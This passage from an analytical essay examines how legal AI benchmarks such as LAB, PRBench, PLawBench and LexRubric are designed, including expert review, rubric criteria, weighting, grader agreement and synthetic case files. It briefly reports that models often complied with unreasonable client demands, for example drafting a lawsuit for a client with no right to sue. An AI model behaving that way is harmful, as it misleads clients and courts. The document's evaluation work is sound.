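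The author must also specify the deliverable. In *Material Contract Review*, for example, the agent has to produce a checklist, a risk memo and a log of discrepancies, which are graded on 103 criteria in total. Asking for several deliverables is realistic, but it gives the agent more ways to fail. The all-pass rate alone doesn't show when one file is bad and the other two are good.

### Having a second expert check the task

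Whoever writes a task knows which issue is hidden in which document, so they can easily overlook a missing document or an instruction with two meanings. PLawBench has the most thoroughly documented checks. For each case, one of its 39 experts drafted the facts and the reference answer, and a second reviewed them blind for logical inconsistencies. Senior experts settled remaining disagreements, and law professors at two universities then audited a random 20% of the cases. The process took about three hours per question, or some 2,500 hours in total, and labour costs started at 100 yuan (about $14) per question.

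Other builders mention review more briefly. Practising lawyers peer-review every question in Legal Research Bench, for example. The LAB announcement doesn't mention a second lawyer attempting the tasks, although it invites outside lawyers to review them.

Having a second lawyer attempt a task is a stricter check than having one review it. A reviewer who sees the reference answer can easily find it convincing, while a lawyer who starts from the instruction and the files will discover whether they lead to that answer. Attempts are also much more expensive. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports on 50 complex CoCoBench tasks that would each take a lawyer an estimated six hours. At $500 an hour, having a second lawyer attempt all 50 would cost $150,000. A reasonable compromise is to have someone attempt a random sample of the tasks and review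 the others, then attempt more if the sample turns up many faults.

On nearly 40% of the same 50 tasks, the attorneys who reviewed the results judged CoCounsel's answer stronger than the reference answer, so one expert's answer isn't the upper limit of quality. Thomson Reuters was evaluating its own product, but it had little reason to make its reference answers look weak.

### Closed files or open research

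With a closed set of files, every system works from the same facts, and the author can decide in advance what a correct memo must contain. The test also stays the same from year to year. But it can't measure legal research well, which is a large part of the job for many lawyers. Harbor lists 100 tasks, and the only research task among them is about the rules for disclaiming warranties on a new product. In Vals AI's harness, the agent has to answer it from the files and from memory.

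Open research is closer to how lawyers work. In one CoCoBench task, written by a former antitrust partner at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, a client has just received an antitrust complaint and wants to know what defences it has. The agent starts with only the complaint and has to pick out the important facts, research the law on each claim and defence, and write a memo for the client.

Legal Research Bench works in a similar way, with 413 questions and tools for searching case law and the web. In a sample question, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. Both trailers break down, and the manufacturer that had promised to repair them goes bankrupt. The agent must find out whether the trucking company can stop paying rent and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. The answer depends on special rules for finance leases, which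 the question doesn't mention.

Somebody has to keep checking the reference answers for open-research tasks, because a new statute or decision can make an answer wrong. Two systems tested on different days may also find different material on the web, which makes it harder to tell whether the model or the search results caused a difference in scores.

Some designs fall in between. The August 2026 extension of *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026), for example, is set in a fictional law firm with 266 matters, so the agent has to search a large but fixed collection.

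### Ordinary tasks or hard ones

Leading models' scores on BigLaw Bench rose from about 60% in 2024 to about 90% by early 2026. In March 2026, Harvey responded with BigLaw Bench: Research, a set of US case law problems that it built with the data company Snorkel AI. Harvey selected problems that leading models could not solve even with web search.

Harvey recognised that making a test obscure is an easy way to make it hard, but also makes it useless. It therefore began with realistic tasks, such as finding the best case to cite or planning a claim, and then looked for examples that the models failed. In one example, the buyer of a business has promised the seller further payments that depend on the business's later results. The buyer then reorganises the business, and the question is whether this breaches the purchase agreement.

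Harvey counted an answer as a failure if it met less than 60% of the criteria. It reasoned that a slightly flawed analysis with good citations still gives a lawyer a head start. LAB's all-pass standard is much stricter, which makes some sense because a lawyer will build on a research answer, whereas a LAB memo is supposed to be nearly ready for the client.

Selecting problems that models fail makes the scores unrepresentative of ordinary work. Suppose a model can solve 800 of 1,000 typical research problems, and a builder keeps only the 200 it can't. The model will score about zero on the finished test. The selection can also distort rankings. If a second model also solves 800 of the 1,000 but shares only 100 of the first model's failures, it will score 50% and look far better, although the two are equally good on the full set. Harvey looked for problems that several leading models failed,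 which should reduce this effect among those models, but a new model may still have an unfair advantage over them.

BigLaw Bench had the opposite bias, favouring tasks the models could do. Neither score is a good estimate of how much of a lawyer's weekly work a system could handle. A builder who wants both an estimate and a challenge should use a random sample of tasks for the estimate, collect hard tasks separately, and never average the two scores.

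### Clients, counterparties and missing facts

Most legal benchmarks don't include a client for the model to talk to. One task Yang and colleagues used is drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant. This tests preparation for the interview, but not the harder part, which is noticing during the conversation that the client has left something out. LAB's files are supposed to contain everything the work requires, so an agent that never asks for missing information usually does no worse.

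For PLawBench's consultations, experts turned real judgments into stories as a client might tell them, with emotional language, misleading details and deliberate gaps. A client may claim to have been "defrauded" when the facts don't amount to fraud in criminal law. The model earns points for asking about the missing facts that matter. In a dispute over a loan of 50,000 yuan, it gets three points for asking whether one of the people involved personally signed the IOU.

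Some of PLawBench's drafting tasks include unreasonable demands from the client. Shi and colleagues found that models often complied, for example by drafting a lawsuit for a client who had no right to sue. They think this is why most models scored lower when drafting for plaintiffs than for defendants. A test with reasonable instructions and complete files would not have revealed the problem.

A builder can also simulate the client. In *OmniaBench* (2026), a general test of agents that includes an environment for managing legal matters, a second language model plays the user and reveals the request over several messages. But the simulated client may respond differently to each agent, so the agents don't face exactly the same task. The builder also has to check that the simulated client's answers stay consistent with the scenario.

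Negotiation raises the same difficulty. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, June 2026) added 500 contracting tasks to LAB, each covering one moment in a negotiation. In the paper's example, the other side has returned a services agreement with new demands. The agent has the earlier drafts, emails that record past concessions and a playbook with the company's permitted positions. It should accept what the parties have already agreed, keep bargaining over credits for poor service, reject a right to terminate after a single bad month, and refer the choice of governing law to a human.

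The task ends when the agent hands in a revised contract and an internal list of open issues. The rubric can show whether the agent stayed within its authority. But nobody replies to the new draft, so the test can't show whether a concession helped close the deal or invited further demands. Grupen and colleagues plan interactive versions with a simulated counterparty.

### One country's law or several

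Judging by their names, the great majority of the 100 LAB tasks on Harbor's list concern American law. The names mention the US tax authority, the Food and Drug Administration and American health privacy law. The exceptions include a task on the European Union's AI Act and one on international arbitration.

Harvey added tasks from the UK, Australia and Spain to BigLaw Bench in February 2026, working with more than two dozen experts. One Spanish task concerns six competing technology companies whose personnel directors agree to cap salaries and not to hire each other's staff. Harvey's researchers cross-reviewed the work, but the local experts had considerable freedom to choose tasks they thought valuable in their country. This freedom made the collection more varied and probably more realistic, but it also means that a lower score in Spain than in the UK could simply reflect harder tasks.

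Allens (2025), an Australian law firm, puts the same 30 questions to new models each year to track their progress on Australian law. The questions cover ten practice areas. Each is worth more than three percentage points, so small changes in score mean little. The firm runs its test alongside a similar one on English law by Linklaters.

Shi and colleagues chose to cover only Chinese law, and argue that making a benchmark more realistic often makes it less general. For a firm that practises under English law, a LAB score is therefore only indirect evidence. The firm can still reuse some of LAB's material, which is free. Much of the Crestview task is finding clauses and comparing definitions, so an English lawyer could adapt it by changing the contracts' governing law and correcting whatever depends on American rules. A task about a motion to reopen US deportation proceedings would be of no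 use to the firm.

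## Writing the rubric

A rubric puts in writing the things a partner checks when reading an associate's memo, which few partners write down. Shi and colleagues illustrate its effect with an answer about a couple who divorced on paper, kept living together and later won a lottery. The answer scored 76.5 out of 80 without a rubric and 49 with one, partly because it left out the couple's reason for divorcing and one of the main statutes. They chose the example to make this point, but it shows how easily a fluent answer can hide gaps.

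### From a partner's questions to criteria

The rubric for the Crestview memo has 57 criteria on nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents. According to Grupen and colleagues, each issue has four to nine criteria, which cover the facts, the severity of the problem, the money at stake and the recommended action. A partner would ask roughly the same questions about a risky contract: what the clause says, whether this deal triggers it, how bad that would be, and what the client should do and by when.

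Some criteria require only one fact from one contract, such as the loss of exclusivity under the Pinnacle licence. Others require the memo to draw on the whole file to add up the financial exposure, build a single timeline of consents and waivers, and reconcile the agreements' conflicting definitions of "change of control".

Here is how a lawyer might write the criteria for the Pinnacle licence. Only the loss of exclusivity comes from LAB, and the other details are fictional. Suppose Crestview's best-selling product depends on software licensed from Pinnacle and earns $31 million a year. Pinnacle can waive the clause if Crestview asks at least 30 days before closing.

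1. The memo states that the Pinnacle licence becomes non-exclusive after a change of control.
2. The memo states that the sale of all of Crestview's shares is a change of control under this licence.
3. The memo rates the risk as high, or uses an equivalent term such as "serious".
4. The memo gives the annual revenue that depends on the licence as $31 million.
5. The memo recommends a step that would protect the buyer from the loss of exclusivity, such as a waiver from Pinnacle or a lower price.
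6. The memo states that a waiver request must reach Pinnacle at least 30 days before closing.

A memo can meet any one of these and miss the others. An author can easily forget the second, because the answer is obvious to someone who knows the deal. But a memo that quotes the clause without checking whether this purchase triggers it is of little use to the partner. Each LAB criterion also applies to a particular output file, so the right figure in the wrong file presumably earns no credit.

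Writing the answer before the criteria helps, and the *LexRubric* experts did this for every question. They had also agreed in advance what to expect of an answer in eight common situations, such as missing facts, unsettled law and urgent deadlines, so that different authors would set similar standards. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, required the author of each criterion to justify it in writing. Each task took its author 10 to 20 hours, including grading three sample answers.

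### Repairing bad criteria

*PRBench* and *LexRubric* have nearly the same rules for a good criterion. It should be legally correct, test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and make sense on its own. Together, the criteria should cover everything a good answer needs without testing the same point twice.

The criterion "The memo adequately addresses the Pinnacle risk" is too vague, because one grader would pass a memo that mentions the clause and another would want figures and a plan. To fix it, the author has to decide what an adequate memo contains, such as "The memo states that Pinnacle could license the same software to Crestview's competitors after the sale." Published benchmarks contain vague criteria too, and one of ProfBench's style criteria is "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use."

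The criterion "The memo gives the revenue at risk as $31 million and recommends asking for a waiver" tests two things at once. A memo with the right figure but no recommendation fails it, just as a memo with neither does. Splitting it into two criteria lets the first memo earn credit for the figure.

Some double criteria are harder to spot. The sample rubric in *Introducing the Legora BAR* (Legora, 2026), from another company that sells AI software to lawyers, includes the item "Identifies every material change-of-control provision". If there are nine such provisions, a memo that lists eight fails just as a memo that lists none does, and the result doesn't show which provision is missing. LAB instead has separate criteria for each issue.

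The criterion "The memo recommends making Pinnacle's written waiver a condition of closing" is too specific. A memo that recommends a lower price or a new exclusive licence could be just as good but would fail. The fifth criterion in the list above avoids this by stating the purpose of the step and giving examples, but the grader then has to judge whether an unlisted step would protect the buyer. Where only one answer is right, as with a deadline or an amount, the criterion should be exact.

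Even experts who know these rules break them. A sample question in *LexRubric* asks who gets paid first from the sale of a car: a lender with a registered mortgage, a second lender who took the car as a pledge, or a repairer keeping it until someone pays the bill. One criterion requires the answer both to cite Article 456 of the Chinese Civil Code and to say that the repairer comes first. The sample answer put the repairer first without citing the article, so it earned nothing on that criterion. It earned eight points on a separate criterion that also checks whether the repairer comes first, so the rubric tests that point twice.

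A sample from *PRBench* has more repetition. In it, a lawyer wants a defence strategy for a New Hampshire man charged with felony wiretapping after filming a police officer. Four of the criteria require, in slightly different words, that the answer say the officer could not expect privacy. Three of these carry eight points each, so an answer that omits this argument loses at least 24 points.

### Pass or fail, weights and penalties

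All of LAB's criteria count equally, and a single miss fails the task. In PRBench and LexRubric, each criterion is also marked yes or no, but carries a weight between −10 and 10. Positive weights reward things the response should contain, and negative weights penalise faults. To make the weights more consistent, PRBench's experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level.

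As in BigLaw Bench, the score for one answer is the points it earns minus any deductions, divided by the positive points available. Suppose the Pinnacle rubric gives 10 points for the loss of exclusivity, 6 for the revenue figure and 4 for a protective step, and deducts 8 if the memo wrongly says the licence ends. A memo that gets the first two right but makes the mistake scores (10 + 6 − 8) ÷ 20, or 40%. Without the mistake it would score 80%.

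These scores depend on how the author phrased the penalty. The author could instead have given 8 points to any memo that does *not* say the licence ends. The positive points would then total 28, and the same two memos would score 16/28 (57%) and 24/28 (86%). The mistake would lower a memo's score by 29 percentage points instead of 40, although the lawyer's opinion of it hasn't changed.

*PRBench* therefore also reports a normalised score, which measures how far an answer is above the worst possible result:

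normalised score = (net total + P) ÷ (positive points available + P)

P is the sum of all possible penalties, here 8. The first memo scores (8 + 8) ÷ (20 + 8), or 57%, however the author phrased the criterion. But a blank page now scores 29%, because it contains no mistakes. PRBench uses the ordinary score for its main results and the normalised score to compare categories of criteria, some of which contain only penalties.

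Legora argues for weighting criteria by importance instead of using LAB's all-or-nothing rule. It says that missing a secondary filing deadline and missing a change-of-control provision are both failures, but "no partner treats them the same". Its sample rubric has two criteria of high importance, one of medium and two of low. An answer that misses only one low-importance criterion scores 90%.

Weights of three, two and one would produce that score. An answer that missed one of the *high* items would then still score 70%, although Legora says that its scores reflect when a document is materially incomplete. Harvey's objection to partial credit therefore applies to weighted scores too. A rubric could instead mark a few criteria as essential, so that missing any of them fails the task, and weight the rest. PLawBench does something similar in its consultation tasks, where an answer that advises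 falsifying evidence loses every point.

PLawBench also gives partial credit within a single item. One item awards five points for concluding that a company can demand payment of 18.88 million yuan with interest, and deducts two points if the answer omits the amount and two if it omits the interest. *LexRubric* criticises such composite items because the grader has to assess several requirements at once. It argues that single-point criteria are easier for cheap LLM judges to apply and make scores easier to compare.

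One advantage of composite items is that they can test the order of an argument. In a PLawBench copyright case, the answer must establish that an image is a protected work before discussing infringement. If the steps are out of order, the answer gets no points for reasoning. Order can matter a great deal in law. In another case, a buyer of cryptocurrency mining machines wants a refund. One model went straight to breach of contract without asking whether the contract was valid, so it applied the wrong rules on refunds.

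Shi and colleagues found that top models' reasoning scores fell by more than 6–8% on tasks with a required order. They conclude that the models' reasoning is fragile, but requiring an order also makes the marking stricter, which would lower scores even if the reasoning were equally good.

The table compares the main designs.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Average per task | How a criterion counts |
|---|---|---|---|
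| LAB | Over 75,000 | About 60 | Pass or fail, all equal |
| BigLaw Bench | Mostly private | Mostly private | Points by importance, with deductions |
| PRBench (law and finance) | 19,356 | 18 | Yes or no, weighted from −10 to 10 |
| LexRubric | 12,337 | 19 | Yes or no, weighted from −10 to 10 |
| PLawBench | About 12,500 | 15 | Points, with partial credit and deductions |

### Categories shared by all tasks

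Criteria differ from task to task, so some builders assign each criterion to one of a few shared categories to show what a model is bad at in general. PLawBench has six categories: identifying issues and facts, legal reasoning, applying legal knowledge, procedure and strategy, constructing claims and outcomes, and professional norms. LexRubric also has six, and PRBench has eight for law.

Category scores can differ widely from the overall score. On *LexRubric*, GPT-5.2 scored 56% overall, with 86% for clarity and structure but only 38% for legal accuracy. A firm would want to know this before giving the model's polished answers to a busy lawyer. However, some categories have too few criteria for their scores to mean much. For example, only 11 of the 1,736 criteria for LexRubric's exam questions concern ethics and safety.

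Shi and colleagues object that general frameworks such as PRBench's don't capture how lawyers reason. They instead wrote a framework for each type of task and then tailored the criteria to each case. This seems sensible, since a good client interview and a good statement of claim have little in common.

### Checking the rubric

A second expert usually finds a lot to correct. The reviewers for *ProfBench* marked 41.4% of criteria as needing improvement at some stage. In one physics task, several criteria used symbols defined only in earlier criteria, so a grader who saw one criterion at a time couldn't have applied them. For LexRubric, several experts independently wrote rubrics for the same question and then merged them. This takes more expert time than a review, but it's more likely to reveal a missing point, because a reviewer tends to think about the criteria already on the page.

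*PRBench* had new experts judge whether each finished criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and they agreed 93.9% of the time. This is a good result, but about one criterion in 16 is still disputed. A typical legal task in PRBench has 17 criteria, so if the disputed ones are spread randomly, about two thirds of the tasks contain at least one. A disputed criterion moves a weighted score by a few points, but under LAB's rule it could decide whether the whole task passes.

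Experts who accept a criterion can still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two experts who graded answers to 101 PRBench tasks had a kappa of 0.589. LexRubric reports the same kappa between its experts and its LLM judge, with agreement on 79% of criteria. If PRBench's experts also judged about half the criteria met, they disagreed on roughly one in five.

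Agreement was much higher in ProfBench, where three graders reached 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure. Subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Many ProfBench criteria ask for a particular number or fact, and its questions are long and specific, partly so that good answers that take a different approach don't lose points. ProfBench also avoids questions that call for creativity. A legal benchmark could raise its agreement in the same way, but it would then leave out much of the work clients pay lawyers to do.

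For PLawBench, Shi and colleagues compared each of three experts' scores with the group's average and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. If the average includes the expert's own scores, as it seems to, these correlations overstate how closely the experts agree. The correlation between any two experts would then be only about 0.6, assuming each pair agrees equally well. On average, an expert's scores differed from the group's by five to eight points.

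Trial runs can find problems that reviewers miss. *LexRubric* tested each rubric on answers from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. If the small model beat the large one, or all three scored about the same, it checked the rubric for faulty criteria. An AI tool suggested repairs, and legal experts approved them. It dropped questions that still didn't separate the models. The experts wrote rubrics for 872 questions, and the finished benchmark has 649.

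This procedure assumes that the larger model gives the better answer, which isn't always true. It also removes sound questions that all the models answer equally well. A benchmark built this way can therefore make the differences between models look larger than they are in ordinary work.

The last check is an audit after the rubrics are finished, such as the law professors' review of a fifth of PLawBench's cases. Errors can still turn up after publication, as they did in LAB.

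### Criteria that nobody can meet

In November 2026, Vals AI reported that Harvey had repaired LAB's private set of 120 tasks. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria and replaced one source document that didn't match its task.

A criterion is unsolvable if nothing in the client matter supports the answer it requires. Suppose a rubric requires the memo to give the Pinnacle revenue as $31 million, but the only document with the figure lists it as $13 million. A careful agent will report $13 million and fail the criterion. Under LAB's rule, it then fails the whole task, even if the memo meets the other 56 criteria. Worse, an agent that miscopied the figure as $31 million could pass.

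If the private tasks average about 60 criteria each, as LAB's tasks do, the 17 faulty criteria are only about 0.2% of the total and could have lowered a model's criterion pass rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Their effect on the all-pass rate depends on how many tasks they were in. The highest possible rate was 99% if they were all in one task and 86% if they were in 17 different tasks. Every model faced the same faulty criteria, so the ranking probably changed little, but all the models looked less capable than they were.

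Software can also make a sound criterion impossible to meet. Some LAB criteria concern the insertions and deletions in a marked-up contract. Vals AI found that the LLM judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word files, so they couldn't check these criteria until Vals AI fixed the problem.

A builder can look for unsolvable criteria with little effort by listing every criterion that all the strong models fail and having a lawyer check each one against the documents. Some of these criteria will be hard but fair. The list should be short, because the top models now meet about 96% of LAB's criteria.

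### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric rewards only what its writer thought of. An agent might notice a tenth problem in the Crestview contracts that Harvey didn't plant, or find a deal structure that avoids triggering the clauses. Either could be the most valuable part of the memo, but neither would score points unless a criterion happened to cover it. This is a concern given how often attorneys preferred CoCounsel's answer to the expert's reference answer. PRBench has a category for "supplemental insight", but its rubric writers also had to think of each insight in advance.

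Rubrics give tone and style little weight. Style accounts for 3% of the criteria in ProfBench, and clarity and structure for about 5% in LexRubric. PLawBench limits formal presentation to less than 10% of the score for drafted documents. This is partly deliberate, since a well-written memo that gets the law wrong is useless. But style is also hard to grade, and the LLM judges in ProfBench agreed with human graders less on style than on facts or reasoning. A rubric can require a summary of less than one page, but it's hard to write a yes-or-no criterion for whether a memo would reassure a nervous board.

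A rubric that only lists things to include also encourages long answers, because an agent loses nothing by mentioning every risk it can think of. A partner would be annoyed by such a memo and might miss the important risk among the trivial ones. Negative criteria, which deduct points, help, but the rubric's author has to guess which irrelevant points will come up. One example in PRBench penalizes discussing a section of the US tax code that has nothing to do with the question.

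Strategy is hard to write criteria for because the best choice often depends on facts outside the file. Asking Pinnacle for a waiver reveals that it has something the buyer needs, and it may demand money. One partner would ask early, while another would keep quiet and negotiate a lower price with the seller. A criterion can check that the memo discusses this risk, but it shouldn't require either choice.

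The same applies to legal questions on which competent lawyers differ. In the New Hampshire example, *PRBench* gives eight points for predicting that the wiretapping charge will probably be dismissed and deducts points for raising other pretrial defences, such as suppressing evidence. The rubric treats one lawyer's opinion as the right answer, since a cautious defence lawyer might want to mention these other defences, which its writer presumably considered a distraction.

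Shi and colleagues accept that legal reasoning seldom has a single correct answer, and asked their experts to put sound reasoning first. To apply this, a rubric writer can accept any of several conclusions if the memo gives reasons, or require the memo to present both sides. If reviewers still can't agree on what a good answer must contain, it's probably best to drop the criterion.

The main reply to these objections is that explicit criteria can be checked and disputed. If an expert gives a memo seven out of ten, nobody can tell whether it lost points for the law, the figures or the prose. A lawyer who thinks PRBench is wrong about suppression can point to that criterion, remove it and see how the scores change. Harvey could remove 17 bad criteria from LAB because each was a separate statement that somebody could compare with the documents. But such an audit tests the criteria one at a time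 and doesn't show whether the total score matches lawyers' preferences.

The reply is also weaker for private rubrics, which outsiders can't inspect. Legora has published only one of its 5,161 cases. Anyone can read public rubrics, and Grupen and colleagues invite lawyers to audit LAB's. But even at one minute each, LAB's 75,000 criteria would take a lawyer 1,250 hours to read, which costs $625,000 at $500 an hour. A firm could audit just one practice area, which has on average about 52 tasks and 3,100 criteria. One lawyer could read those in a week or two. If the firm runs the tasks itself, it can remove the criteria it disagrees with and recalculate the scores.

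## Using synthetic documents and model-written material

Many newer legal benchmarks use synthetic documents, which software generates for the test, partly because firms can't publish their clients' files. Public documents are easier to get, but a model may have read them in training, and even if it hasn't, it can often guess what they contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a clause in each of 119 recent public contracts and asked six models to recover it. The models were right 87% of the time, although companies had filed 112 of the contracts after August 2025, when training ended for the two models with a published date. The models did best on standardised documents such as promissory notes (98%), but were right only 59.8% of the time when the hidden clause reversed the usual market or legal rule. So a test built on ordinary contracts can reward a model for expecting the usual terms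 instead of reading the contract.

Large matters are also too expensive to write by hand. The median LAB task has only seven source documents, according to *Parthenon Law* (2026), but *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes a data room with more than 3,500 documents and about 45 million tokens (roughly 34 million words). A lawyer who wrote 500 words an hour and charged $500 an hour would take about 67,500 hours to write that much, at a cost of about $34 million.

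### What software writes and what a lawyer must check

| Material | What the software makes | What a lawyer must check |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Contracts, emails, memos and other files | The files contain the facts that the rubric relies on, and don't contradict each other by accident |
| Scenarios | The client, the deal or dispute, and its hidden problems | The events are believable, and the law leads to the expected answer |
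| Rubric drafts | Candidate criteria | Each criterion is correct and worth including, and nothing important is missing |
| Sample answers | Answers for trying out a rubric or an LLM judge, or for use as a reference | The mistakes resemble those in real work, and any reference answer is right |

A builder can also combine real and synthetic material. For *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a language model planted contradictions in real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. A model also screened the contradictions for quality, so nobody knows how many a lawyer would consider serious. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) pairs recent decisions of New York's highest court with synthetic claims about them, some deliberately misleading. Because the underlying documents are real in both cases, a lawyer has less to check.

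Scenarios can also start from real events. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, uses 461 Chinese and American court cases. A model separated what each side alleged from what the court accepted, and 25 legal annotators corrected the result against the original opinion. The annotators then turned each case into a client's story. Software flagged places where the client used court jargon, and a second legal expert reviewed each case.

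By contrast, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) uses material written entirely by a model. It tests whether models can judge compliance with the European Union's AI Act, but companies publish almost none of the technical documentation that such a test needs. A small OpenAI model therefore described a fictional AI system, planned how the system would comply with or breach one article of the Act, and then drafted the documentation. It produced 120 excerpts this way, a third of which were meant to comply.

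Marino and colleagues had three legal experts rate how likely each excerpt was to comply, and used the median rating as the answer instead of the plans. This was wise, because the experts sometimes disagreed with the plans. Of the 360 ratings, 154 called compliance likely or very likely, but only 120 ratings were of excerpts meant to comply. So at least 34 times, an expert thought a system probably complied when the model had been told to write a breach.

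### From a short specification to 9,288 files

LAB: Firm Knowledge, the August 2026 extension built around a fictional law firm, shows how Harvey generates documents at scale. Pereyra and Grupen start each of the 266 matters with a specification of about 1,000 tokens. It names the client and the kind of project and lists facts that the files must contain, such as a 10% escrow (part of the price that a third party holds back), a two-year non-compete clause, or a lawsuit settlement. The software turns each specification into 10 to 200 documents and assigns each fact to particular files. The finished firm has 46 clients, 9,288 files and 108 million tokens.

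Harvey then derives the answers to the 250 tasks from the specifications. Suppose a task is to find every deal with a 10% escrow and a two-year non-compete. The specifications show which deals qualify, but the agent can't see the specifications and has to search the files.

This makes review practical. The specifications total about 266,000 tokens, a 400th of the full text, and a lawyer could read them in two or three days. But they only describe what the software was supposed to write. If it also put a 10% escrow and a two-year non-compete into some other deal, the answer key would omit that deal, and an agent that found it would get no credit. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 met about half of the criteria, and their all-pass rates fell to zero on tasks with long lists of items to find. Pereyra and Grupen attribute this to agents that stop searching too early. They are probably right, but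 errors in the answer key are also more likely when the list is longer.

LAB Diligence applies a similar approach to company purchases. In the data room described above, the fictional Helios Cloud Holdings wants to buy Sentinel Cloud Security. Pereyra modelled the deal loosely on Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, copying its industry, size and type of acquisition. The agent has to find dozens of planted issues and recommend what to do about them, and it is scored on hundreds of criteria. Some issues sit in one contract, such as an important customer's right to leave after a takeover. Others can only be found by combining several documents. For example, product lawyers' memos and technical specifications show that Sentinel's use of open-source software could expose some of its key intellectual property.

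An issue can also be a missing file. For example, the data room contains no proof that Sentinel owns or leases certain offices, and a good agent should flag this. Such gaps are realistic, but generated data rooms probably also have accidental ones, which the rubric won't cover. Harvey says that a single LAB Diligence task can involve up to 80 million tokens and that none of its baseline systems met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Without an audit for accidental gaps and contradictions, it's hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to agent errors.

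### What "expert-written" means in LAB

Grupen and colleagues describe LAB's criteria as "expert-written". Mercor runs a LAB leaderboard in partnership with Harvey, and its *Harvey LAB* goes slightly further, saying that practising attorneys wrote the rubrics. But the acknowledgements in Harvey's announcement credit a "document and scenario generation pipeline" with helping to scale up task creation. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) says only that Harvey's team built the 120 private tasks.

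Harvey doesn't say in its announcements what share of LAB a model wrote, or which model. Most likely, lawyers supplied the original matters and the standards for good work, while software produced most of the documents and some of the plots. "Expert-written" refers to the criteria, not the contracts and emails, and may include criteria that a model drafted and a lawyer edited. Lawyers could have written all 75,000 criteria by hand. At ten minutes each, that would take 12,500 hours, slightly less than Thomson Reuters reports for CoCoBench. For the training data of its Tenet model, Harvey used experts both to create material and to repair synthetic material.

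Alexander, whose company competes with Harvey, contrasts tasks created by experienced practitioners with synthetic scenarios that treat another model's answer as correct. His criticism is fair when a model supplies the answer, because the benchmark then counts that model's mistakes as correct. It applies less to LAB if lawyers did decide what each criterion requires.

### Model-written rubrics and sample answers

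*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) comes close to testing whether a model could have drafted LAB's criteria. It used 20 LAB tasks, 16 to develop its method and four to test it. GPT-5.6 Sol received the instruction and the documents but not Harvey's rubric. It looked for possible criteria in several ways, such as going through contracts clause by clause or following a company's name from file to file.

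For each of the four tasks, the model produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria, which covered 87.6% of Harvey's criteria on average. A rubric that long is unusable. When a program picked the 60 most promising candidates, coverage fell to 34.9%, although the best possible 60 would have kept it at 87.6%. The program favoured candidates that resembled many others, so it probably picked the same points repeatedly and dropped rarer ones.

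Karkehabadi and colleagues also used a model, not lawyers, to decide whether two criteria matched, and they tested only four tasks. Still, the result suggests that it is sensible for software to make a long list of candidate criteria and for a lawyer to choose from it. At one minute per candidate, choosing would take the lawyer six to eight hours per task. The lawyer would also have to add any criteria the software missed. In one development task, about a fifth of the missing criteria depended on knowledge from outside the documents.

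Builders use sample answers to try out a rubric or an LLM judge before the real test. It's easiest to have models write them, but this may make the judge look more reliable than it is. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how well models mark mathematical solutions by other models and by real students. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the right mark to 67.6% of the model-written solutions but only 37.7% of the students'. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 51.6% and 33.9%. If the same is true in law, a judge that does well on model-written memos may be much less reliable on memos by associates. This matters most for benchmarks that compare AI systems with lawyers.

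### How synthetic files go wrong

The most common fault is probably an unintended contradiction. Karkehabadi and colleagues describe a text that mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, while the schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. A lawyer should flag this in a real file, and it would make a good planted issue. But if the software introduced it by accident, a careful agent will spend time on a problem that the rubric ignores, or fail a criterion because it relied on the figure the rubric doesn't expect. Such a fault often shows when several strong agents report the same discrepancy and the rubric doesn't mention it.

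Planted issues can also be too easy to spot. Unless told otherwise, a model tends to write ordinary terms, so the only strange clause in a contract may be the planted one. When Marino and colleagues first tried short prompts, the breaches came out obvious, superficial and unrealistic. They improved the prompts with help from some of their legal experts, and the experts later gave the finished excerpts a median plausibility of four out of five. If weak models find the planted issues as often as strong ones do, the issues may be too easy.

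Synthetic files are usually tidier than real ones and more uniform in style. Ahuja (2026) tested models on financial and regulatory documents in *The Checking Problem* and notes that the synthetic ones had no scanning faults, broken tables or inconsistent drafting. Synthetic requests can also be too tidy. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) studied systems that look up documents before answering, and found that synthetic questions were generally more specific and technical than those of real users. Some builders therefore add disorder. Shi and colleagues put incorrect legal terms and irrelevant details into their drafting tasks, and Harvey organises its fictional firm's folders differently from one matter to the next.

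Errors of law are harder to detect. To avoid factual errors, Ahuja used a script, not a language model, to choose the figures and then write the documents around them, so nobody could misread a document when preparing the answer key. But one key still wrongly listed a client's figures as meeting the legal thresholds, when they fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for the right answer, while a third looked perfect because its answer contained the same error. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only because the result looked implausible.

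Finally, synthetic material may favour models related to the one that wrote it. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compared search systems on real queries and on queries written by GPT-4 or T5, an older Google model. Nearly all the systems scored higher on the synthetic queries, which were systematically biased in favour of systems based on the model that wrote them. This bias may be small in some tests. An OpenAI model wrote the AIReg-Bench excerpts, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best with the experts. Harvey's announcements don't name the model that wrote LAB's documents, so outsiders can't easily check LAB for this bias.

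### Do the scores carry over to real files?

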